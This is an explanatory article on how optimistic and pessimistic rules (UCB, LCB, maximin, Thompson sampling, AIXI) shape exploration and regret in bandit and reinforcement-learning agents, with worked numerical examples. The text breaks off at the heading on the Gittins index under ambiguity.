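# Optimism versus pessimism in exploration by learning agents

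## Learning by acting under uncertainty: the basic ideas

An agent that learns by acting gets its information from the results of its own choices. A doctor who wants to know how well a new treatment works has to prescribe it to a patient, whose care then depends on that choice. Optimism and pessimism are two rules that such an agent can follow when it knows a lot about some of its options and little about others. An optimistic agent values each option at the best level compatible with the evidence, while a pessimistic agent uses the worst level, and both then take the option with the highest value. The two rules can pick different options from the same data, and they then produce different data because the agent only learns about the options it takes.

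Computer scientists, statisticians and economists have all studied how to choose between these rules, mostly in separate literatures, and "pessimism" means something slightly different in each.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest model of learning by acting is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, that pay out at different and unknown average rates. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the study of such problems to the 1930s and point to modern uses in ad placement, website optimisation and packet routing.

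The problem is hard because the agent never sees the payoffs of the arms it didn't choose. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses the running example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to one treatment, but never how the same patient would have responded to another. If every round revealed the rewards of all the arms, the agent could average each arm's rewards and choose the arm with the highest average, and its choices would not affect what it learned.

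In many tasks, an action affects later rounds as well as the current one. The standard model for these tasks is the Markov decision process, which adds a state, meaning the agent's present situation, such as the position of a vehicle or the health of a patient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the process as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor γ below 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected discounted total of the rewards it earns. A bandit is the special case with a single state, so the agent's actions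 never change the situation it faces next. With more states, the agent may not know where its actions lead, and it may have to take several unrewarding steps to reach the state it wants to learn about. Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn good policies in such processes.

### Exploration and regret

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from it, even though it may bring less immediate reward. Exploitation means acting on what the agent already knows.

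A greedy agent, which always chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far, can settle permanently on a worse arm. Foster and Rakhlin give a small example. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. Suppose the agent tries each arm once and then acts greedily. One time in four, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial. Its average is then 0 while the other arm's is 0.5, so the agent never tries it again. More rounds do not help, because they only add observations of the worse arm.

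Regret measures what such mistakes cost. Write μ(a) for the true average reward of arm a and μ* for the highest of these averages. If the agent pulls arms a₁, a₂, …, a_T over T rounds, its regret is

T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Equivalently, regret is the sum over all arms of the arm's gap (how far its average reward falls short of the best arm's) times the number of times the agent pulled it. The gaps use true averages, not the rewards the agent happened to receive, so luck in the rewards does not count. The greedy agent stuck on the arm that averages 0.5 adds 0.25 to its regret each round, or about 250 over 1,000 rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

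Regret is always measured against a benchmark, most commonly the best single arm. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, also measure it against the policy that collected the agent's earlier data. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, measures it against the highest expected reward an agent could guarantee in the worst case if it knew which conditions were possible. An agent can do well against one of these benchmarks and badly against another.

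### Two arms, S and N

The agent never sees μ(a). It sees the average of n noisy rewards, and it needs some idea of how far off that average might be. A confidence interval supplies one: it is a range, computed from data, that contains the unknown average with a stated high probability. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the average of n rewards misses the true value by more than w at no more than 2·exp(−2nw²). Setting that bound to 0.05 and solving for w gives a half-width of

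w = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) ).

Sentenac and colleagues use a half-width of the same form, with the number of arms in place of the 2. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times the data.

Suppose the agent has tried one arm, S, 100 times and another, N, only 4 times.

| | Arm S | Arm N |
|---|---|---|
| Times tried | 100 | 4 |
| Average reward so far | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Half-width | 0.136 | 0.679 |
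| 95% confidence interval | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0 to 1 |

The formula gives N an interval from −0.28 to 1.08. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can clip the interval to that range. After four trials, the agent still cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1 at this level of confidence.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) and lower confidence bound (LCB) rules use the same intervals, calculated from the same evidence, but compare different ends of them. UCB picks the arm with the highest upper end, which is N, at 1 against 0.64 for S. LCB picks the arm with the highest lower end, which is S, at 0.36 against 0 for N.

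A greedy agent would also pick S here, since 0.5 is higher than 0.4. But if N's four trials had averaged 0.6, the greedy agent would switch to N, while LCB would stay with S because N's clipped interval would still run from 0 to 1. LCB penalizes an arm for being unfamiliar, regardless of its average.

The later choices matter more than the first. Suppose the agent follows UCB, keeps computing its intervals the same way, and N goes on averaging 0.4. The upper end for N falls as the trials accumulate, and after 30 more of them it drops below 0.64 and the agent returns to S. If 0.4 and 0.5 are the true averages, the agent has given up 30 × 0.1 = 3 units of reward by trying N. Under LCB the agent pulls S, so the interval for N does not change and its lower end stays at 0. As long as the lower end for S stays above 0, the agent will not try N again, however good N may be.

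An agent that recomputes its intervals every round needs wider ones, because a 95% guarantee for one arm at one moment does not cover hundreds of checks on several arms. Chen and colleagues, for example, include the logarithm of T²/δ in the half-width, where δ is a small failure probability that the designer chooses. The S-and-N example omits this widening to keep the numbers simple.

### Risk and ambiguity

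The interval for N describes ignorance of a single fixed number. Economists and philosophers have long argued over a deeper kind of ignorance, in which the agent has no probabilities to work with. The economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which numerical probabilities can represent, from "unmeasurable uncertainty", which they cannot. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) noted that many doubted the distinction mattered for behaviour, and argued that unmeasurable uncertainty does affect how people choose. It is now called ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty.

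The standard illustration uses two urns, and Kosoy gives a version with prices. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually price red and black equally within each urn, but they pay less for the bets on urn II. No single probability can explain this. Someone who assigns probability q to red in urn II and maximises expected money values the bet on red at 100q dollars and the bet on black at 100(1 − q) dollars. These prices add up to $100, as they do for urn I, so the urn II prices cannot both be lower than the urn I prices.

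A credal set represents an agent's beliefs as a closed convex set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian belief. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it includes its own boundary. Neither condition restricts the agent in practice. The expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its parts, so adding the mixtures and the boundary doesn't change the worst case for any option.

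Under the maximin rule, an agent with such a belief finds the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the credal set gives each option, then takes the option for which this figure is highest. This highest figure is the maximin value, the most expected reward the agent can guarantee. If the credal set for urn II lets the probability of red lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on red is worth $40, because the probability of red could be as low as 0.4. A bet on black is also worth $40, because the probability of red could be as high as 0.6. Bets on urn I are still worth $50.

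How severe maximin is depends entirely on the size of the set. Ellsberg described people who behave conservatively "without actually expecting the worst", and who give bad outcomes somewhat more weight than their best estimates warrant. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 produces this mild discount, while an interval from 0 to 1 would make both bets on urn II worthless.

Under this rule, unlike under ordinary expected-value reasoning, randomising can help. Someone who flips a fair coin to choose between red and black wins with probability 1/2 whatever urn II contains, so the coin flip is worth $50, while each bet alone is worth $40.

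*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, presents maximin alongside a more demanding test, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. This test does not rank S and N if every pair of averages inside the two intervals is possible, because S could be worth 0.4 and N 0.9, or S 0.6 and N 0.1. Since the evidence does not rank the arms, an agent that has to pull one needs some further attitude toward uncertainty to choose between them. Maximin over those pairs of averages selects S, as LCB does, while using the best case instead of the worst selects N, as UCB does.

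### Three meanings of pessimism

So the same formula gives LCB, maximin choice and a third kind of caution, which suits a game against an opponent. But they address different concerns, and we can use urn II to illustrate the differences.

Suppose first that the contents of the urn are fixed and that the bettor may draw balls, putting each one back, before naming a price. A cautious bettor might offer only the lower end of the confidence interval. If half the draws are red, the offer is $0 after 4 draws, about $36 after 100 and about $49 after 10,000. This caution about statistical error guards against mistaking a lucky run for a good arm, and it fades as data accumulate.

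Aversion to ambiguity need not fade with experience. Suppose somebody refills the urn before every draw by a method unknown to the bettor. Past draws may then be little help in predicting the next one, and the bettor may keep discounting the bet for its unknown probabilities, however many draws there have been. The robust Markov decision processes that Chen and colleagues describe are somewhat similar. The agent plans for the worst transition probabilities within a set distance of an estimated model. More data improve the estimate but don't reduce the distance, which the designer chooses. By contrast, the penalty that LCB subtracts from an arm's average shrinks with every trial of that arm.

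If the person who takes the bet fills the urn after hearing the colour, every bet is worth nothing. If they have to fill it first, choosing the colour by coin flip again guarantees the bettor a bet worth $50. Here pessimism is a defence against an adversary, and the worst case is what the opponent is expected to try to bring about. Kosoy points out that choice with credal sets has the same mathematics as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but that the "opponent" in the credal-set case only represents an attitude to unquantifiable uncertainty. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi treat payoffs drawn from fixed distributions and payoffs set by an adversary as the two extreme cases of the bandit problem. In the adversarial case, the agent can learn even if no arm has a stable average payoff.

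Confusing these meanings can lead to wrong conclusions. An argument that pessimism is prudent with a small dataset does not show that it is prudent against an opponent, and a proof that worst-case choice prevents an agent from learning a fixed average may not apply to an urn that somebody keeps refilling.

The S-and-N example suggests that the choice between optimism and pessimism depends on what the agent can still do with the information it gains. If N is worth 0.7 and S 0.5, staying with S forgoes 0.2 per round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. If N is instead worth 0.4, trying it and returning to S loses 3 units in total. With thousands of rounds left, trying N therefore risks little compared with what it could gain, and UCB has regret close to the lowest that any method can guarantee. With one round left, or with a fixed dataset that it cannot add to, the agent cannot use anything it might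 learn from N, so the case for caution is much stronger.

The harder problem is whether one agent can be both optimistic and pessimistic. An agent may face some unknowns that it could resolve by trial and others that no amount of data will resolve. It would want to explore the first kind and guard against the second. But choosing the action with the best worst case does not, by itself, give the agent any evident reason to explore. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose beliefs are built from credal sets, is one attempt to supply that reason.

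## How optimism makes an agent explore

UCB leads an agent to try unfamiliar arms without any separate instruction to explore. In the S-and-N example, the agent tried N for about 30 rounds and then returned to S. A short proof shows more generally that an agent using UCB pulls each worse arm a limited number of times, and that the limit is lower for arms that are much worse than the best.

### The rule and its proof

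Suppose there are K arms and T rounds. The agent first pulls each arm once, because an arm with no data has no upper limit, and from then on it always pulls the arm with the highest upper end. For rewards between 0 and 1, an arm with n pulls gets the half-width

w = √( ln(2KT/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the formula from the S-and-N example with 2KT/δ in place of 2/0.05. The extra width ensures that the intervals for all K arms over all T rounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

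Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance, but here the number of pulls depends on earlier rewards. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, solves this problem by imagining that each arm's rewards are already written on a tape, which the agent reads one cell at a time. The inequality applies to the first cell, then to the first two cells, and so on, so the interval is valid wherever the agent stops reading.

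Suppose every interval contains its arm's true average, and the agent has just chosen an arm whose true average is D below that of the best arm.

1. The best arm's upper end is at least its true average, μ*.
2. The agent chose the worse arm, so that arm's upper end is also at least μ*.
3. The worse arm's observed average is at most w above its true average, so its upper end is at most 2w above its true average.

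It follows that D ≤ 2w. The agent chooses the worse arm only while the arm's interval is at least as wide as its gap. Putting the formula for w into D ≤ 2w gives

n ≤ 2·ln(2KT/δ) / D².

*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) extends this argument to a family of optimistic rules that differ mainly in how they compute the interval.

Each pull of the worse arm adds D to the regret, so the arm adds at most about 2·ln(2KT/δ)/D in total. The number of rounds, T, appears only inside the logarithm, so going from a thousand rounds to a million adds only about 7 to the logarithm. The regret of a greedy agent stuck on a worse arm grows a thousandfold over the same range.

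The T inside the logarithm is partly a product of the method. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) constructs confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at all times and depend on K/δ and the number of pulls, but not on the number of rounds, T. With probability 1 − δ, total regret stays below a constant however long the agent runs. In the remaining cases, regret can grow in proportion to time. To keep average regret low, the designer has to shrink δ as T grows, which puts the logarithm of T back into the bound.

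### How large the regret can get

The bound 2·ln(2KT/δ)/D goes to infinity as D shrinks, although an arm that is almost as good as the best one adds little regret. Splitting the arms at some gap ε gives a bound that avoids this problem. Arms with smaller gaps add a total of at most εT to the regret, because each pull adds at most ε. Arms with larger gaps add at most about K·ln(T)/ε. The two amounts are equal when ε = √(K·ln(T)/T), and total regret is then at most a constant times √(KT·ln T), whatever the true averages are. Chen and colleagues prove a version for rewards with standard normal noise, in which expected regret is at most 8√(KT·ln(T²/δ)).

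An idealised example with two arms shows the rough sizes involved. The better arm averages 0.5, with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. In this example, each arm's observed average always equals its true average, so luck plays no part.

| Gap D | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret | Limit on pulls from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 133 | 27 | 680 |
| 0.1 | 424 | 42 | 2,718 |
| 0.05 | 1,126 | 56 | above 10,000 |
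| 0.01 | 3,700 | 37 | above 10,000 |

The agent quickly rules out an arm with a gap of 0.2, and it loses little reward each time it pulls an arm with a gap of 0.01. It loses the most reward in total at intermediate gaps, which lie close to the splitting point in the argument above, about 0.04 here. The actual counts fall well below the limits because the proof allows for the worst noise the intervals permit. Exploration also tapers off on its own. In the row with gap 0.1, the worse arm gets 37 of the first 100 pulls but only 424 of all 10,000.

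Slivkins shows that no algorithm can do much better than UCB in the worst case. The proof starts with a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. Any procedure that tells the two apart with 99% reliability needs more than 1/(4ε²) flips. Now take K arms that each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one, which does so with probability (1 + ε)/2. If the number of rounds T is below a small constant times K/ε², the agent cannot test all the arms enough, and for many positions of the better arm it will usually miss it. Each round spent on another arm loses ε/2 in expected reward. When ε is about √(K/T), T is just too small to find the better arm reliably, and the total expected loss is a constant times √(KT). Every algorithm therefore has expected regret at least that large on some bandit problem. UCB matches this bound apart from a logarithmic factor,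 which Audibert and Bubeck later removed with a refined rule.

An agent can get close to the lower bound without optimism. Successive Elimination has the same regret bounds as UCB, but it pulls all surviving arms in turn and drops an arm once the upper end of its confidence interval falls below the lower end of another arm's. Slivkins traces both results to one property, that an arm the agent has pulled many times cannot be much worse than the best one. Rules that fix their exploration in advance lack this property. An agent that samples every arm equally for a set period and then commits to the apparent winner has a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. So in an ordinary bandit, it matters that exploration responds to the rewards, and optimism is one simple way to achieve this.

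### Why an optimistic choice either pays or teaches

The proof uses the fact that when an optimistic agent picks an arm, the upper end of that arm's interval is at least as high as the best available average. If the arm's true average is near that upper end, the agent earns nearly the most it could. If the true average is far below, the interval must have been wide, and the pull helps to narrow it. The agent therefore can't keep losing much without also learning, and the amount it can learn about each arm is limited.

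Pessimism has no such mechanism. In the S-and-N example, LCB stayed with S and so received no further evidence about N.

Optimism also differs from plain curiosity. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) compare an option whose return lies between 0 and 0.3 with one whose return lies between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that seeks out uncertainty would try the first because its range is wider, even though its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimist would ignore it. If there were a third option with a return between 0.2 and 0.85, the optimist would take that one, since it might turn out to be the best of the three. Optimistic agents check whether an option is as good as it might be, but don't try to find out exactly how bad a poor option is.

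### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, a natural approach is to estimate the transition probabilities from past data, compute the best policy for the estimated model and follow it. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach only exploits. If a region looks poor in the data because the agent has hardly visited it, the computed policy avoids it.

There are two main ways to add optimism. UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010, keeps a confidence region around the transition probabilities. It considers every model in the region and follows the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable one. UCB-VI, which Azar and colleagues published in 2017, keeps a single estimated model and adds an exploration bonus to the value of each action. Suppose that an episode lasts H steps and each step pays at most 1. UCB-VI works backwards from the last step,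 setting

value of an action = reward + expected value of the next state + bonus,

and capping the result at H, the most that an episode can pay. The simplest bonus is about H/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step. With H = 10, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bonus is 5 after 4 visits and 1 after 100.

The backward calculation produces planned exploration. In a corridor with an untried action at the far end, the bonus on that action raises the value of the last state, which raises the value of walking there from the state before, and so on back to the entrance. The agent sets off down the corridor even though no step along it gives a reward. A rule that added the bonus only when the agent chose among its current actions would give it no reason to start.

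The bandit proof also works here. If the bonuses are large enough, the computed value of the starting state is at least the true optimal value. The agent's regret in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which the calculation overestimates the value of the agent's policy. That overestimate comes mainly from the bonuses along the path the agent takes, and these bonuses shrink with each visit.

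Suppose there are X states, A actions and E episodes. Over many episodes, the regret of UCB-VI is at most about √(XAH³E), ignoring logarithms, which is the lowest rate any algorithm can guarantee when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. To reach this rate, UCB-VI needs a better bonus than H/√n, one that depends on how much the value of the next state varies. This bonus lowers the bound because the variances over a whole episode add up to at most H² on average, whereas bounding each step separately gives H³. The known bound for UCRL2 in the same setting is larger by a factor of at least H√X, or about 32 with 10 states and 10 steps.

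UCB-VI's guarantee holds only after roughly X³AH³ episodes. For a small problem with 10 states (X), 2 actions (A) and 10 steps (H), that is 2 million episodes. Chen and colleagues report that later optimistic algorithms achieve the best rate from the start.

### Optimism in general environments

In a Markov decision process, the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Sunehag and Hutter drop this requirement and let what happens next depend on the agent's whole history. In their simplest case, the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. It picks the environment and policy that together would give the most reward, and follows the policy until an observation contradicts the environment. It then removes every contradicted environment from the list and chooses again.

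As long as nothing contradicts the chosen environment, the agent is receiving exactly the rewards it was promised, and these are at least as high as the best it could earn in the true environment. It may be wrong about the world and still act optimally. It can fall short only in the run-up to a contradiction, and each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list. With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are more than ε below the optimum is at most

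(number of environments − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

For 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible value), this comes to about 2,280 steps.

Lists of possible environments can get long. If a world has 20 fixed yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ possible worlds, or about a million. Sunehag and Hutter therefore build environments out of "laws" that each predict only part of the next observation. In this example, 40 laws are enough, two for each feature, and one observation that contradicts a law rules out every world that includes that law. The bound then grows with the number of laws instead of the number of worlds.

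Sunehag and Hutter also ask whether such an agent is rational. In the classical theory, an agent that accepts a bet must reject the opposite bet, apart from ties. They allow it to accept both. Accepting both at once could guarantee a loss, but their agent takes one bet at a time and sees the outcome only of bets it accepts, so the information it gains adds to the value of accepting. They prove that an agent satisfying the weakened rules acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted any bet favourable under at least one of them. A maximin agent accepts a bet only if it is favourable under all of them.

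### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, explores by chance instead of optimism. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what the arms might be worth and updates it by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. In each round, it draws one possible set of values from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest value in that draw.

In the earlier example, S averages 0.5 over 100 trials and N averages 0.4 over 4 trials. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the posteriors are treated as normal distributions, the agent draws a higher value for N than for S, and so tries N, about 35% of the time. If N still averages 0.4 after 100 trials, this drops to about 8%, and it keeps falling with more trials. Unfamiliar arms get more trials because their draws are more spread out, and the agent never has to compute an upper limit.

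According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), finding the most favourable model and policy is often computationally intractable outside simple bandits, but exploration by random draws can be tractable and have almost as good a guarantee. UCB-VI avoids this problem when there are few enough states to list in a table.

### Why a Bayesian agent may stop too early

A Bayesian agent that plans ahead seems to need neither device. It has a prior over what the arms might be worth, calculates how each outcome would change its later choices, and picks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, so its calculation already includes the value of information. But it explores only while it expects the information to add more reward than exploring gives up, and it can settle permanently on the wrong arm. The economist Michael Rothschild made this point in 1974 about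 a shop that learns about demand by trying different prices.

A small case with two arms can be solved exactly. The familiar arm always pays 0.5. The new arm pays 1 with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, which the agent initially considers equally likely, and otherwise pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try the new arm and abandon it once failures outnumber successes by two. The agent then puts the chance that the new arm's probability is 0.7 at about 16%, so another pull has an expected payoff of 0.36. That is 0.14 less than the familiar arm pays, and the discounted benefit of perhaps discovering a good arm is too small to make up the difference. The agent returns to the familiar arm and stays with it, because pulling it reveals nothing about the new arm that could change the agent's beliefs.

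If the new arm is the good one, this happens with probability (3/7)², or 18%. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, waits until failures outnumber successes by four, which cuts the probability to 3.4%. The probability stays above zero for any discount factor below 1.

The agent's policy is optimal in expected discounted reward under its prior, but it does badly when judged by regret over many rounds. UCB in its original form behaves differently because the half-width of each arm's confidence interval contains the logarithm of the current round number, so the upper end of a neglected arm's interval rises until the agent tries that arm again.

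### AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment, with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. Hutter conjectured that its performance would approach the optimum on average over time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. The key step in Orseau's proof is showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

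Sunehag and Hutter give an example in which an agent starts at the left end of a line of six states and can move left or right. The leftmost state gives a reward of 0 and the next four give −1. The last state gives +1 in the good environment and −1 in the bad one. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the end and staying there is worth about +3.1 in the good environment, while walking there and back is worth about −6.1 in the bad one. A Bayesian agent will go only if its prior gives the good environment a probability of at least 66%. With equal weights it stays in the leftmost state, where the reward is 0 in both environments, so it never learns which one it is in. An optimistic agent compares +3.1 with 0 and goes right. If it is in the bad environment, it loses about 6.1 once and then stays at the left end.

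A large prior does not fix this, because whether the trip looks worthwhile depends on the prior's weights. Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI does become optimal if its prior is optimistic, meaning that the expected value under the prior is never lower than the value available in the true environment. Adding a third environment with an enormous reward at the end of the line would be enough to make the agent go there. Sunehag and Hutter also propose an agent that has several priors and acts on whichever gives the highest expected value, so only one of them has to be optimistic enough at each point.

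Even so, Lattimore and Hutter show that, for any computable discounting, no agent's future discounted reward converges to the optimum in every deterministic computable environment. Suppose that "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. An agent that converges to the optimum must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. Another environment looks identical up to that point, but after it a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 from then on, which this agent will never find. Optimality on average is a weaker requirement, because it allows exploration to continue forever as long as it becomes rarer. Some agents meet it under ordinary discounting, though none of them is computable.

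### When the informative action is a poor one

An optimistic agent tries an action because the action might be good, so it has no reason to take one that is certainly poor but very informative. Suppose a doctor could order a test that treats nothing but reveals which of two drugs suits the patients. The highest possible reward from the test itself is zero, so a doctor following an optimistic rule would never order it and would compare the drugs by prescribing them.

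*The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows that this can happen even in linear bandits, where the arms' average rewards depend on a few shared unknown numbers. One version of its example has three arms and two unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, whose true values are 1 and 0. The number ε is very small.

| Arm | Average reward | True average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | θ₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | (1 − ε)θ₁ + 16εθ₂ | 1 − ε | ε |
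| Probe | θ₂ | 0 | 1 |

The rival is better than the main arm if θ₂ is above 1/16, so the agent has to rule that out. It can keep pulling the rival and look for a difference of ε. Over n rounds this takes about 2·ln(n)/ε² pulls, each of which loses ε of reward, for a total loss of about 2·ln(n)/ε. Or it can pull the probe, which measures θ₂ directly. Each pull of the probe loses 1, but about 512·ln(n) pulls are enough because the agent only has to tell 0 from 1/16. With ε = 0.0001, the agent loses about 512·ln(n) by using the probe and 20,000·ln(n) by using the rival.

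An optimistic agent stops pulling the probe too early. With confidence sets of about the narrowest width that Lattimore and Szepesvári derive, the upper end of the probe's confidence interval drops below 1 after about 8·ln(n) pulls. The agent is then confident that the probe is not the best arm, long before it has measured θ₂ well enough to rule out the rival. It then has to pull the rival itself to rule it out, and its regret grows in proportion to 1/ε. With a small enough ε, its regret exceeds that of the best possible algorithm by any chosen factor. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because draws in which the probe beats the main arm soon become vanishingly rare.

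This result concerns the very long run. With ε = 0.0001, an agent that pulled the rival in all of a million rounds would lose only 100, while 512·ln(n) is about 7,000. Probing reduces the total loss only after roughly 100 million rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that both optimism and Thompson sampling are close to optimal in the worst case. Their example shows that an agent can lose a lot by ignoring what one action reveals about another, but it gives little reason to abandon UCB for ordinary bandits.

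### When one trial can be ruinous

The argument that an optimistic choice either earns a high reward or teaches the agent something also assumes a limit on how much the agent can lose from a single mistake. Every bound above relies on such a limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a problem without one. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, for a reward that may be a loss of any size. If losses grow with the input's distance from familiar ones, and very distant inputs are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms do this when they begin by pulling every arm once. An agent that never commits learns nothing, and its regret grows in proportion to time wherever committing would have earned more than abstaining. When every input is far from any familiar one,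 the agent has no safe way to learn whether to commit, and the best policy is to abstain throughout.

In a Markov decision process or a more general environment, a mistake can be permanent even when rewards are bounded. Hutter gives the example of a choice between two actions, one leading to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, with no clue which is which. The guarantees for optimistic agents in general environments hold only trivially here, because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position, and an agent in an inescapable trap is already doing that. Sunehag and Hutter suggest letting a pessimist first rule out any action that leads to disaster in some environment on the list, then letting an optimist choose among the rest. In Hutter's example, the pessimist would rule out both actions, and the agent would have to reconsider both.

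## How worst-case choice can stop an agent from exploring

A pessimistic agent can miss a better arm even when trying it could do no serious harm. In the S-and-N example, LCB stayed with S, and no result from the four trials of N could have changed that. Even if all four had given perfect rewards, the lower end of N's interval would have been 0.32, against 0.36 for S. A fifth perfect reward would have made LCB choose N, but LCB never tried N a fifth time.

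Further pulls of S make a switch even less likely. If S keeps averaging 0.5, its lower end reaches 0.49 after 10,000 pulls. The agent will leave S only if S itself does badly.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound on the probability of this lock-in. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products and choose one. Each product starts with m reviews. Suppose every customer follows LCB, and the products are too close in quality for m reviews to settle which is better. Then the probability that nobody ever buys the better product is at least a constant times 1/√m, so quadrupling the number of initial reviews only halves this bound.

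The proof needs the better product's initial reviews to average below some level by bad luck, and the worse product's running average to stay above that level from then on. The better product's half-width stays at its initial size because nobody buys it. The worse product has at least as many reviews, so its half-width is no larger. Since its average is also higher, the lower end of its interval is always higher. The argument works for intervals of any width, as long as m is large enough to keep the lower ends above zero, so the same bound applies to mild pessimists, extreme pessimists and greedy customers.

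A small share of optimists can prevent the lock-in. They keep buying the better product until its reviews are accurate, and the pessimists then follow them. But the optimists need wide intervals, with half-widths that grow with the logarithm of the number of customers. With narrower intervals, even a population of only optimists can get stuck.

### Planning ahead under maximin

LCB looks only one round ahead, so planning further ahead might lead an agent to explore. Suppose a maximin agent picks a policy for all 1,000 rounds at the start, knowing that S averages 0.5 and that N averages either 0.3 or 0.7. A policy's guaranteed total is the lower of its expected totals under these two models.

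| Policy | Total if N averages 0.3 | Total if N averages 0.7 | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play S | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Try N 50 times, then keep the arm that looks better | about 490 | about 700 | about 490 |
| Always play N | 300 | 700 | 300 |

The agent always plays S, and would do so even if the trial of N were shorter. Until it first pulls N, it sees only rewards from S, which look the same in both models. So any policy that might try N might also try it when N averages 0.3, and each pull then takes the expected total further below 500. A single pull lowers the expected total by 0.2 in that model but could lead to a gain of almost 200 in the other. Maximin gives that gain no weight because it doesn't occur in the worst case, whereas an agent that minimised its largest regret would count it.

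### When maximin does lead to exploration

This argument depends on a model in which trying the new arm is never worthwhile. Suppose instead that one arm averages 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it ignores its results, the most it can guarantee is an expected total reward of 500, by flipping a coin to choose an arm in every round.

The agent can do much better by learning. Suppose the arms are A and B, and every reward is 0 or 1. A success on A or a failure on B is evidence that A is better, and the opposite results favour B. The agent can pull whichever arm has more evidence in its favour and flip a coin when the evidence is equal. On average, it pulls the worse arm about three times, losing an expected 0.4 each time, and earns about 699 whichever arm is better. Learning raises the total in both models, so a maximin agent learns.

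Now add a third arm that always pays 0.5. The agent still does best by learning about A and B. But if it also considers a third model possible, in which A and B both average 0.3, each pull of A or B earns 0.2 less on average than the safe arm in that model. The agent then takes the safe 0.5 in every round and never explores. Without the safe arm, every policy would earn 300 in the third model, and maximin would not favor any policy over another.

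An agent may also have some idea of how likely the bad model is. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) uses the minimax theorem to show that the most a maximin agent can guarantee by committing to a policy is the lowest value a Bayesian agent would get under any prior in the maximin agent's credal set. So we can usually tell whether a maximin agent explores by checking whether a Bayesian agent with the least favourable prior would.

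In the earlier Bayesian example, a familiar arm always pays 0.5, a new arm pays 1 with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. A Bayesian agent tries the new arm if it gives the 0.7 case a probability of at least about 23%. A maximin agent whose credal set for that case runs from 30% to 70% therefore tries the new arm, while one whose set runs from 15% to 85% does not, although both sets are centred on 50%.

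The agent with the narrower set also gives up on the new arm sooner than the Bayesian agent that starts at 50%. It stops once failures outnumber successes by one, instead of two. If the new arm is the good one, giving up sooner raises the chance of abandoning it from 18% to 43%.

### The Gittins index under ambiguity

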